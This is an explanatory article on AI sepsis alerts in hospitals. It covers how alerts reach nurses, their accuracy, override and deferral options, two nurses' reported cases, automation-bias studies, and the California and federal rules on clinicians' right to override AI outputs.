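# Clinicians' authority to override or defer AI alerts and orders, and when those alerts should interrupt nurses

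## AI alerts, AI orders and a nurse's shift

Hospital software can monitor a patient's electronic record for signs that the patient is getting worse and warn staff. The best-known target is sepsis, a disordered response to infection in which the body injures its own organs. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, cite estimates of 48.9 million cases and about 11 million deaths a year worldwide. Fluids and antibiotics help more the earlier they start, but early sepsis is hard to spot because its signs, such as a fast pulse and a mild fever, also occur in many less serious illnesses.

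Some of these systems apply fixed rules, such as two abnormal vital signs plus one failing organ. Others are AI, meaning statistical models fitted to the records of past patients. An AI output is any prediction, alert, recommendation or order that an AI system produces about a patient. An alert is an AI output that warns a clinician that a patient may need attention. Many hospital instructions for nurses concern the older rule-based alerts, but the nurse's role is much the same with either kind.

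### From the record to the nurse's screen

COMPOSER is a neural network that UC San Diego Health began using in two emergency departments in December 2022. Once an hour, it takes each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, existing illnesses and medicines from the record and computes a score for the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. To limit false alarms, it outputs "indeterminate" if a patient's data look too unlike the cases in its training set. If the score passes a threshold, the next emergency nurse to open that patient's chart sees a pop-up with the measurements that raised the score most.

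The nurse can give one of three answers: no infection suspected, sepsis treatment already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately", which comes with a secure chat to the doctor. Nurses chose to notify the doctor for about 55% of alerts. A doctor who agrees starts the sepsis bundle, a set of tests and treatments with time limits. It includes a blood test for lactate (which rises when tissues run short of oxygen), blood cultures, intravenous antibiotics within three hours and, for patients with shock or low blood pressure, 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. Boussina and colleagues sent the alert to nurses because nurses open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and might not open the relevant chart.

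Ochsner Health, a hospital system based in Louisiana, sends its most urgent alerts to more people. According to its *Revolutionizing Sepsis Management* (2024), nurses and doctors each see their own version on screen, and a phone notification goes to the attending physician and a group of staff who specialise in deteriorating patients. Neither arrangement is standard, as the review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* found the literature inconsistent on who should receive the alert and what threshold should prompt escalation.

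UC San Diego set COMPOSER's alert threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. Health systems also choose their own thresholds for the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. According to Epic, the records company that makes the model, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025.

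In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested that version at four American health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 in one system and 29, 35 and 37 in the others. At those thresholds, a patient scoring 30 would trigger an alert in two of the systems but not in the other two.

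### How often an alert is right

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be right. In the study by Wong and colleagues, it ranged from 13% to 26% of flagged hospital stays.

Those figures look poor for a model that separates septic from non-septic patients fairly well. But sepsis is uncommon even among hospital patients, so a modest error rate among patients without it produces far more false alarms than correct flags. In the analysis at the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, and the model flagged 60% of them, or about 25. It also flagged 17% of the other 959 stays, or 163, so only 25 of its 188 flags (13%) were correct. Lowering the threshold would catch more sepsis, but ordinarily a smaller share of the alerts would be correct.

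The positive predictive value also depends on what counts as one alert. When Wong and colleagues counted each score above the alert threshold separately and checked whether sepsis began within four hours of it, the value fell to between 2% and 4%. A hospital can't meaningfully compare two products without knowing what each figure counts as an alert and what time window it uses.

When 13% to 26% of sepsis alerts are correct, a nurse who disbelieved every alert would be right at least 74% of the time, but would also dismiss the alerts for every septic patient the model had found.

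### Interrupting, overriding, deferring

An interruptive alert, usually a pop-up, stops the current task until the clinician responds. UCLA Health's *ED Nurses—Sepsis BPA* (2017), a tip sheet for an older rule-based system, describes the system's pop-up as a "hard stop" that the nurse must address. A non-interruptive alert appears in a list, banner or icon that the clinician opens when ready. One example is the worklist in Northern Light Health's *Rapid Response & Sepsis Worklist and Dashboard* (2023), which staff use to sort and track patients in decline.

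The same alert can be passive or interruptive. On Ochsner Health's wards, if the score crosses the threshold before the nurse opens the chart, a section of the screen turns orange or red without interrupting the nurse. If the score crosses the threshold while the nurse is already in the chart, a pop-up appears when the nurse files observations or opens the orders screen. A nurse who tries to leave the chart without responding to the alert gets a reminder and cannot exit until they respond, so even the passive version becomes interruptive if it is ignored.

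Clinicians override an AI output when they decide against it, and defer one when they postpone responding without rejecting it. A nurse who responds to a COMPOSER alert by selecting "no infection suspected" has overridden it, and the software withholds the alert for that patient for the next eight hours. Ochsner has built a deferral option, called Sepsis WATCH, for patients who have a high score but fewer than two signs of body-wide inflammation. Choosing it schedules hourly vital signs for four hours, after which the alert returns, or sooner if the patient gets worse.

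Deferrals can be much shorter. Children's Healthcare of Atlanta's *IPSO Reminders* (2023) describes a score-based alert that repeats every 15 minutes until the nurse records a decision about a sepsis huddle, a quick team meeting. A nurse in the middle of a resuscitation can choose "defer huddle", which pauses the alert for 30 minutes.

Some responses don't fit these categories. Nurses left about 5.9% of COMPOSER alerts unanswered, and the log doesn't show whether they disagreed, meant to come back or never read the message. Many systems have no button for deferring an alert. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 15 clinicians at a Boston hospital, one of whom wished for a way to minimise an alert and return to it. All 15 were prescribers, so the wish may or may not be common among nurses.

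### One hospital system's instructions

Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) is a two-page sheet for ward nurses at the Maine hospital system. It describes a rule-based alert that fires when a patient's record shows at least one sign of organ dysfunction and at least two of the SIRS criteria, which are signs of body-wide inflammation such as an abnormal temperature, pulse, breathing rate or white-cell count. The nurse gets a pop-up and a sunburst icon on the patient list.

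The nurse then has to notify the provider (the doctor or other clinician with authority to order), get direction on the patient's care, and document the notification in the record. Clicking a red X clears the alert and stops it from reappearing. If the nurse closes the window without clearing the alert, they can still retrieve the message from the task bar.

After that, no new sepsis alert fires for 48 hours unless the patient progresses to shock. Certain treatment plans also silence the system. Plans for cardiac surgery silence it for 48 hours, those for labour and delivery for 8 hours, and those for stroke, trauma and many operations for 4 hours, presumably because these patients often have a fast pulse or a raised white count for reasons other than infection. Palliative care plans silence it permanently.

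The written steps set no deadline for contacting the provider, though other hospitals do set one. *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* describes a protocol, also rule-based, that gives the nurse five minutes to make a first assessment and the core team 15 minutes to reach the bedside. Northern Light's ward sheet also has no step for a nurse who thinks the alert is wrong. Under Northern Light Health's *Use the Sepsis Module* (2025), the alert opens with the patient's chart, and a provider who judges that sepsis isn't indicated can pick a reason from a menu. On paper, then, the nurse's role is to pass the alert to the provider, who decides what to do. The record keeps the time the alert fired, the values that triggered it and the time of notification, so a manager could measure the delay.

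Nurses in the emergency department have slightly more control over the display. According to the separate edition of Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) for emergency nurses, the patient's cell on the room board turns red, and staff can mark the event complete to remove it.

### Who orders, and who carries out

An order is an instruction for a test or treatment. In American hospitals, physicians may write orders, as may nurse practitioners and physician assistants within limits that vary by state. Registered nurses assess patients and carry out orders. They can also start some care under a standing protocol, an order that physicians have approved in advance for any patient who meets set conditions.

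In sepsis care, nurses screen patients, but providers make the diagnosis and order treatment. *Sepsis for ED and Hospital Nurses* (2024), from Munson Healthcare, a hospital system in Michigan, states that a positive screen is not a diagnosis, which is outside nursing scope. Only providers can order the Sepsis Advisor, Munson's package of sepsis care. At the hospital in *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen*, the outgoing and incoming nurses screen every patient together at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. If the screen is positive, the nurse notifies the physician and starts the lactate test and blood cultures, but antibiotics require a physician's order.

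An AI-generated order is one that an AI system suggests, drafts or triggers. The weakest form is a suggestion, where the system recommends a test on screen and a clinician has to enter the order. Ochsner's early alerts worked roughly this way, sending the user to a screening form that named the orders to place. A draft awaiting signature goes further, because the software fills in the order and a prescriber only has to sign it. Ochsner's current alert to doctors lets them queue a panel of sepsis orders from inside the alert.

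An order can also come through a standing protocol. Physicians authorize the order in advance, and the nurse acts on that authority when the AI output meets the protocol's condition. Under Ochsner's first design, some nurses did not feel they had the authority to place the lactate orders that the form recommended. Ochsner rewrote its guideline to state that they could, and its very-high-risk alert now arrives with the lactate order already selected. To decline, the clinician must press a button that reads "Cancelling order, disregard protocol". A tired nurse could easily read that wording as an admission of wrongdoing.

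Last, an order can take effect without anyone signing it. At Munson Healthcare, sepsis alerts automatically place orders for three blood tests (a blood count, a metabolic panel and lactate) if the record doesn't already contain them. Munson's system appears to be rule-based, but an AI score could trigger the same orders. Someone still has to draw the blood, though no clinician has looked at the patient and decided that it should be drawn. A prescriber makes that decision when the system only suggests or drafts an order, and under a standing protocol the nurse at least confirms that the patient fits.

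Nurses' duty to question orders that look unsafe predates AI software. A nurse is accountable for giving a treatment, whoever wrote the order. For example, the fluid in the sepsis bundle comes to 2.4 litres for an 80-kilogram patient, and in severe heart failure it can end up in the lungs. A nurse who sees that risk should hold the fluid, call the prescriber and explain the concern. If the prescriber's answer doesn't resolve the concern, the nurse should take it up the chain of command, to the charge nurse, a supervisor or another physician, and record what happened.

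That duty covers AI-generated orders too, because it doesn't depend on a human having written the order. But the procedure relies on the nurse being able to call the prescriber, which works when a provider has signed the AI's draft. If nobody signed the order, the nurse has to find the provider responsible for the patient, who may not know the order exists.

### Twelve hours on a ward

Hospital nurses in the United States commonly work 12-hour shifts, often from seven to seven, with several patients each. The shift starts with handoff, the transfer of information and responsibility from the outgoing nurse. The nurse then assesses each patient, taking vital signs, listening to the chest, and checking wounds and intravenous lines. Medication rounds follow at set times through the day. For every drug, the nurse checks the order, prepares the dose, confirms the patient's identity, gives the medicine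 and records it. Between these tasks, the nurse handles admissions, discharges and phone calls and talks with worried relatives. The shift ends with another handoff. At Munson, staff also use the sepsis checklist at handoff, so that the next caregivers know what the team has and has not done.

Nurses chart throughout the shift, recording observations, care and medicines in the electronic record. Much of this goes into flowsheets, which are spreadsheet-like grids with a column for each time. Jacques, Will and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Nurses' Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record*, cite counts of 631 to 875 flowsheet entries per nurse in a 12-hour shift, about one a minute. The nurses in their focus groups estimated that documentation took 10% to 50% of the shift, while *Time Burden of Electronic Medical Records on Nurses and Physicians*, a Saudi study, reports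 an average of 5.43 hours per shift in the record.

Sepsis alerts tied to the chart tend to arrive partway through a nurse's task, when an interruption can cause an error. COMPOSER's pop-up appears when someone opens the chart, and Ochsner's appears when the nurse files observations or goes to the orders. Nurses open charts to do something, often to give a medicine or record a finding. The vital signs they enter are also among the data that raise or lower the sepsis score.

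At Ochsner Health, once one user has dealt with a patient's alert, no one else will get the same alert for that patient for 24 hours. This rule is meant to prevent duplicate orders, but it complicates shift changes. If the day nurse answers an alert at 6:50 p.m., the night nurse will not see a pop-up and will have to learn of it from the handoff or the sepsis list.

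## Should a nurse be able to overrule the system?

A veto right is the authority to override or defer an AI output without asking permission first or being punished afterwards. Two American nurses have told reporters about sepsis alerts that prompted care they thought wrong for their patients. One refused and the other complied. Both cases rest on the nurses' own accounts.

### Adam Hart and Melissa Beebe

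Adam Hart has worked for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, he was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an ambulance crew brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While the crew gave its report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

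When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Failing kidneys can't clear extra fluid, so a rapid infusion may end up in the lungs. Hart said so, and the charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because the AI system had raised a sepsis alert. He refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume.

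A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the case but said the hospital regards AI as a support for its staff's judgment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the magazine article as its only report and the alert's developer as unknown. Scientific American did not report whether the woman turned out to have sepsis. Even if she did, and the alert was correct, the treatment that followed from it was wrong for her.

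The person who insisted on the fluids was also a nurse, so a rule giving nurses the last word would not have settled the argument. The rule would have to specify which nurse, presumably the one who had examined the patient.

In June 2023, Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told *The Wall Street Journal* about an alert that had flagged one of her patients for sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises her account. Beebe was sure that the alert was false and that the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia, which can push the white-cell count far outside the normal range. She said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for any flagged patient, that she needed a physician's approval to override the alert, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's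 blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test came back negative.

UC Davis described its rules differently, telling the *Journal* that the protocol recommends the blood draw but doesn't require it. A nurse who feels strongly that the draw makes no sense should use clinical judgment and contact the physician, it said. It said it disciplines nurses for an override only when the decision is blatantly against standards of care.

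In both versions, a nurse who disagrees calls a physician, but they differ on whether she is asking for permission or reporting a decision. A hospital that wants the decision to be hers has to say so in writing, because a nurse who fears discipline will assume she needs permission.

### The case for a veto

Some important information about a patient never enters the electronic record, so a model can't use it. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that examples include how patients answer questions and how they walk. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, described patients who clearly look unwell even though their lab results and monitors show nothing abnormal.

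In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four adult wards scored their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of the shift and whenever their worry changed. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the nurses' worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours.

Researchers at Columbia University built a warning system, CONCERN, on nurses' behaviour. It tracks how and how often nurses check on a patient, on the theory that a worried nurse looks in more often and writes more notes. The system was tested in a multisite randomised trial, according to UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that it shortened the average stay by more than half a day and lowered the risk of sepsis by 7.5%. These results suggest that nurses'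 concern contains information that vital signs don't.

Another argument is that a nurse remains accountable under her licence for the treatment she gives. If a hospital can compel her to give a treatment and she can be blamed for it, she has responsibility without the authority to meet it. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found no empirical study of accountability or redress after an AI-related error, so how often nurses are blamed is unknown.

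Beebe told the *Journal* that she felt moral distress, the strain of knowing the right thing to do and being unable to do it. The union National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% (about 43) could override the algorithm freely, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union has campaigned against hospital AI for years, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, so its members' answers are a poor guide to how common the problem is among all nurses.

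Nurses who have no official authority to overrule an AI system may also find unofficial ways around it. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports on an August 2026 poll of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a market-research firm. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, while 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts and 33% were less willing to report a near miss. The poll is small and commercial, but concern about workarounds is sound because they usually leave no record, whereas a hospital can learn from an override that is logged with a reason.

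The last argument concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a trauma centre in Michigan, told the *Journal* that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Clinicians also warned that penalties for overriding the AI would make staff rely on it even more. On this view, nurses who are not allowed to overrule the system will stop considering whether they disagree with it.

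### The case against

Hospitals installed sepsis alerts because clinicians miss sepsis. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies of what health workers in 14 countries think goes wrong. Most emergency nurses and resident physicians had limited knowledge of sepsis. Staff blamed short contact with patients, heavy workloads and warning signs too vague to notice consistently. In *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, a study with 14 interviewees, one nurse said the software sometimes served as a reminder of something they might miss.

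Knowing a patient well can mislead a nurse as well as inform her. In a scenario in American Nurse, an algorithm flags a stable patient after surgery because of subtle changes in her vital signs. Her nurse, who has 15 years' experience, knows that the patient is anxious about going home and that her heart always beats a little fast, and sees that her colour and breathing have improved. The scenario is written so that the nurse is right, but a nurse could explain away a fast pulse in much the same words when a patient is in the first hours of sepsis.

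Beebe's reasoning has a similar weakness. Leukaemia can cause false sepsis alerts, but the disease and its treatment also weaken the body's defences, so these patients are more likely than most to develop sepsis. One negative test doesn't prove that drawing the blood was a mistake. If one in five flagged patients has sepsis, four in five justified blood draws will find nothing.

Alerts may also help patients. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, followed 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. Those exposed to an AI-based warning programme had a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of needing a rapid response team, going to intensive care or suffering a cardiac arrest. This was a cohort study, so differences between the patients could explain some of the gap.

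Transfers to intensive care are also hard to interpret as an outcome. Gallo and colleagues counted them as failures, but Columbia presented the CONCERN trial as a success even though patients in it were about 25% more likely to be transferred. A transfer can mean that staff acted early enough to rescue a patient or that they missed the decline until late. Neither study compared wards where nurses could override the alerts with wards where they couldn't, so a hospital can't infer from either whether a veto would increase or reduce deaths.

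A veto would also make care less consistent. One patient could get antibiotics and another with the same score could get nothing, depending on who was working. Draeger and colleagues found that some staff thought alerts were most useful to junior colleagues, the group Breslin saw trusting algorithms too readily. So the nurses who could gain most from an alert may be the least able to tell when it is wrong. A hospital could give the veto only to senior nurses, but then a new nurse in Hart's position would have had to give the fluids.

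Uniformity also has drawbacks, as in the Nevada case, where the charge nurse was applying the protocol evenly. Staff in the same review often felt that protocol-driven care did not meet individual patients' needs.

### Tired nurses and true alerts

Much of the case against a veto depends on the claim that tired nurses dismiss alerts they should heed. For *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania, where the record system was starting to show AI risk scores, reordered task lists and pop-up reminders. The nurses read short scenarios, such as a high risk score for a patient who seems stable, and said how likely they would be to dismiss or change the recommendation.

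Nurses with more alert fatigue reported a stronger intention to override. On a scale from 8 to 40, the average rose from 9.4 among the least fatigued nurses to 18.9 among the most fatigued. Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the link between fatigue and intention, and the link through moral distress was weaker among nurses who felt safe speaking up in their teams. All the factors together explained only 34% of the variation between nurses.

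The researchers also sorted the nurses into three groups, which they called over-trusting (26.8%), balanced (41.0%) and resistant (32.2%). They formed the groups from fatigue, distress, workload, sleep, resilience and team climate, and added the trust labels afterwards. They did not measure whether any AI output was correct, so they could not establish that any nurse trusted the system too much or too little. If the labels are accurate, nurses on the same ward would respond to an identical alert in three different ways.

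The survey recorded what nurses intended to do, and the researchers had no logs of real overrides. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on the tools. Because all the answers came from one sitting, the survey also cannot establish the direction of cause. Fatigue may make nurses dismiss good alerts, or a run of bad alerts may have made them both tired and sceptical.

Mitchell estimated that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Taking away tired nurses' authority to override alerts would not reduce the number of false alerts or make the nurses less tired.

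### When the prediction is wrong

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University, ran an experiment on nurses and misleading AI predictions, which they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases on a screen that showed vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither.

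Participants rated their concern for each patient on a ten-point scale, and did well if they were more concerned about patients with real emergencies than about the others. They performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of 100% would mean that participants could no longer tell the two kinds of patient apart, and a larger fall would mean that they were more concerned about the patients without emergencies.

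The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, and seeing its predictions made nurses do worse on those cases. Explanations helped little. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance fell sharply even when the annotations shown beside a wrong prediction did not support it. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a later study of physicians and lay people in which explanations sometimes hurt more than they helped.

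Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a smaller effect in 259 clinicians, nearly all of them in hospital medicine. The clinicians chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, alone or in combination. On the diagnoses the AI got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions.

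A second group saw a notice in place of the doubtful predictions, saying that the model was deferring the decision to them. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as reassurance, although each had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't. The researchers chose which predictions to hide by looking at the true diagnoses, so a real system would do worse. A hospital that plans to hide its least certain alerts can't assume that staff will go back to judging as they did before.

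These results weaken one argument for a veto. Participants in both experiments were free to disagree with the AI, with no charge nurse insisting and no threat of discipline, yet wrong predictions still made their judgments less accurate. Permission to override helps only a nurse who has noticed the error, as Hart had.

However, participants in both experiments worked from charts and case descriptions, so they lacked the nurse's main advantage, which is being able to see the patient. Hart changed his mind about the fluids because of something he saw on the patient's body. Most of Morey's participants were also students, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to establish how experienced staff would do. The researchers did adjust for clinical experience, and argue that it does not reliably predict who will recover from an AI mistake. Nobody seems to have run the same test at the bedside.

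### What an override rate can prove

Critics of a veto often point to how many alerts clinicians already ignore. Most of the figures come from rule-based drug alerts, which warn a prescriber about an allergy, a duplicate or a dangerous combination. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites override rates of 49% to 96% for these alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that physicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Nurses at UC San Diego overrode far fewer of COMPOSER's sepsis alerts, at most four in ten.

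The volume of drug alerts explains some of this. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts, and for 37.7% they recorded no reason. A prescriber who considered three warnings for every drug would have little time for other work. But some of the warnings mattered. When reviewers checked a sample, they most often faulted the overrides of drug-allergy alerts, which put patients at risk of reactions ranging from hives to anaphylactic shock.

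*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined whether prescribers in American primary care were right to override drug-interaction warnings. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and prescribers accepted 40% of the rest. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harms such as a severe fall in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome (a dangerous reaction to certain drug combinations).

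These percentages should not be applied to nurses and sepsis alerts. A prescriber who overrides a drug alert is standing by a decision already made, often with the relevant facts available, whereas a nurse answering a sepsis alert has to judge whether a patient is getting worse.

The override rate alone also doesn't measure how good nurses' judgment is. If a system sends 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are true, and nurses override 900, the override rate is 90% whether they overrode only false alerts or some true ones too.

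| Nurses' judgment | True alerts overridden | False alerts overridden | Override rate | Share of overrides that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 90% | 100% |
| No better than chance | 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 90% | 90% |
| Worst possible | 100 of 100 | 800 of 900 | 90% | 89% |

A manager who sees only a ward's 90% override rate can't tell whether its nurses have perfect judgment or the worst possible. They could be overriding every false alert and acting on every true one, or they could be overriding all 100 true alerts and spending their effort on 100 patients who aren't deteriorating.

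The last column can also mislead. Reviewers who sampled overrides on the worst ward would find 89% of them correct, even though the nurses had dismissed every alert for a patient in danger. When few alerts are true, most overrides will be correct whatever the nurses do. To tell the three wards apart, a hospital needs to know the share of true alerts that nurses overrode, which it can find only by following up the patients.

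A high acceptance rate doesn't show that clinicians are evaluating the recommendations. Singh and colleagues, who work for a company that uses clinical AI, describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without weighing them. They also sort overrides into five kinds: the clinician knows something the system doesn't, disagrees on the same facts, agrees but lacks the time, follows a local protocol that takes precedence, or lacks the skill or confidence to act. They haven't yet validated this proposed scheme, but it shows how little a click on "override" reveals about the clinician's reason. A nurse who dismisses an alert because two other patients need her at that moment hasn't judged it false, and she needs a way to defer it instead.

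### Refusing a treatment and ceasing to watch

Hart refused to give fluids, but he never claimed that the woman was well, and she got a different treatment for the same low blood pressure. A nurse who overrides an alert may be deciding to withhold the treatment it prompts, to stop thinking the patient might be deteriorating, or both. A decision to withhold treatment can often be reversed while the nurse keeps checking the patient, but a nurse who no longer thinks the patient might be deteriorating loses the means of finding out that the decision was wrong.

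When a nurse dismisses an alert, software often pauses later alerts about the patient too. At UC San Diego, if a nurse answers "no infection suspected", COMPOSER stops sending alerts about that patient for eight hours. By contrast, Ochsner's Sepsis WATCH option lets the nurse hold off on treatment while the patient gets hourly vital sign checks.

Hospital policies can also separate the duty to check a patient from the duty to treat. At Summa Health in Ohio, nurses verify AI outputs before any change in a patient's care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AI-savvy is nursing's new edge*. Kaiser Permanente makes bedside staff evaluate every alert, by Mitchell's account, and the company says that decisions remain with the care team. Combined, these policies would require a nurse to look at the patient but allow her to refuse the treatment. Checking one patient still takes time from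 another, as Mitchell complains, so the nurse also needs authority to finish with a sicker patient first.

How much authority a nurse should have to overrule the system depends on the potential harm of acting on a false alert and of ignoring a true one. Repeating a set of vital signs harms almost no one, but if she skips them, a patient's decline could go unnoticed. She might reasonably defer that task, but she has little reason to refuse it altogether.

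A hospital can defend a rule that a nurse should speak to a physician before declining a blood draw, because the draw carries little risk, roughly one alert in five is correct, and a delay could be serious for a patient with leukaemia. Threatening to discipline her for an honest mistake would be hard to defend, because it gives her a reason to comply and keep her doubts to herself.

Fluids for a dialysis patient are different, because the harm can be fast and hard to undo. The nurse's duty to hold an unsafe treatment has to apply before anyone agrees with her. But dangerously low blood pressure can also kill, so the hospital should require her to get a physician to the bedside at once. In Hart's case, a physician came only because he or she happened to overhear the argument.

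Turning off the system's monitoring of a patient should have the tightest limits, even though it takes one click and looks like the mildest choice on the screen. If the patient is still meant to receive full treatment, the only benefit is fewer false alarms for staff and patient, and if the nurse is wrong, she loses the warning that might have alerted her to the mistake. A hospital could require a second clinician to agree, or have the alert return after a set time or as soon as the patient's condition changes.

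## What the law requires and protects

From January 1, 2027, California's AB 1979 will require hospitals to take "reasonable steps" to protect the independent judgment of clinicians who use AI outputs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 30, 2026. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a guide to the state's new AI statutes by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that he vetoed a related bill, AB 2575, which would have stopped employers from punishing clinicians for overriding an AI output.

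A federal bill, the Right to Override Act, would give clinicians more than either. It was introduced in the Senate in October 2025 as S. 2997 and does not bind hospitals unless Congress passes it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends.

| | Right to Override Act (federal bill) | AB 1979 (California law) | AB 2575 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may override | Any health professional, within their scope of practice | A licensed professional, within their scope of practice | Any worker giving direct patient care, within their scope of practice |
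| How fast | "In a timely manner" | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Punishment for overriding | Forbidden | No specific rule | Forbidden if the override is the only reason |
| Liability for harm to a patient | Patients can still sue the clinician | No specific rule | Developers and hospitals could not escape all liability because a clinician failed to override |
| When an alert may interrupt | No rule | No specific rule | No rule |

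### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* defines overriding an AI output as making a decision contrary to it. The bill covers both models fitted to data and algorithms based on clinical practice guidelines, so it would apply to many older rule-based sepsis alerts. It protects anyone who needs a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, including home health aides and physicians who admit patients to hospitals that don't employ them.

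A hospital using such a system would have to adopt and follow a policy that prevents AI outputs from replacing a professional's independent judgment. The policy would also have to let the professional override an output "in a timely manner" if she judges at the time that this is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. An override that later proves mistaken would still qualify, because the test is her judgment at the time.

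The bill ties the right to override to the judgment of the professional who overrides, so the approval rule that Melissa Beebe described at UC Davis would be hard to defend. The bill does not define "timely" or expressly forbid hospitals from requiring approval first. A hospital might therefore argue that a nurse who phones a physician and gets an answer within five minutes has had a timely override, but the physician would then be making the decision.

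The scope-of-practice limit matters more for nurses than for physicians. A nurse who decides that a flagged patient doesn't need another set of vital signs is making a nursing decision, but if she declares that the patient doesn't have sepsis, she may be making a diagnosis, which is outside nursing scope. Once a physician signs an order that AI drafted, the order is arguably the physician's decision and no longer an AI output, so a nurse who objects to it would have to rely on her older duty to question an unsafe order.

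Hospitals would also have to tell staff that AI is in use and that they may override it, and train them on when and how to do so. Each hospital would need an AI committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including members from any union that represents its clinicians. The committee would meet at least once a quarter and advise on the override policy. The hospital would have to review the committee's suggestions but could reject them.

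Under the ban on retaliation, a hospital could not fire a professional for an override that fits the policy, nor give her a harsher schedule, a poor performance review or a retaliatory investigation. A separate clause protects people who complain about a violation or discuss one with a co-worker. However, the main ban covers only overriding, so it would not protect a nurse who was disciplined for following a wrong alert. AB 2575 would have also protected reliance on an output.

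The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services, which also enforces the federal health-privacy rules, would handle complaints about the policy, the training or the committee. The Department of Labor would handle complaints about retaliation and could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation and up to $769,870 for a repeat violation.

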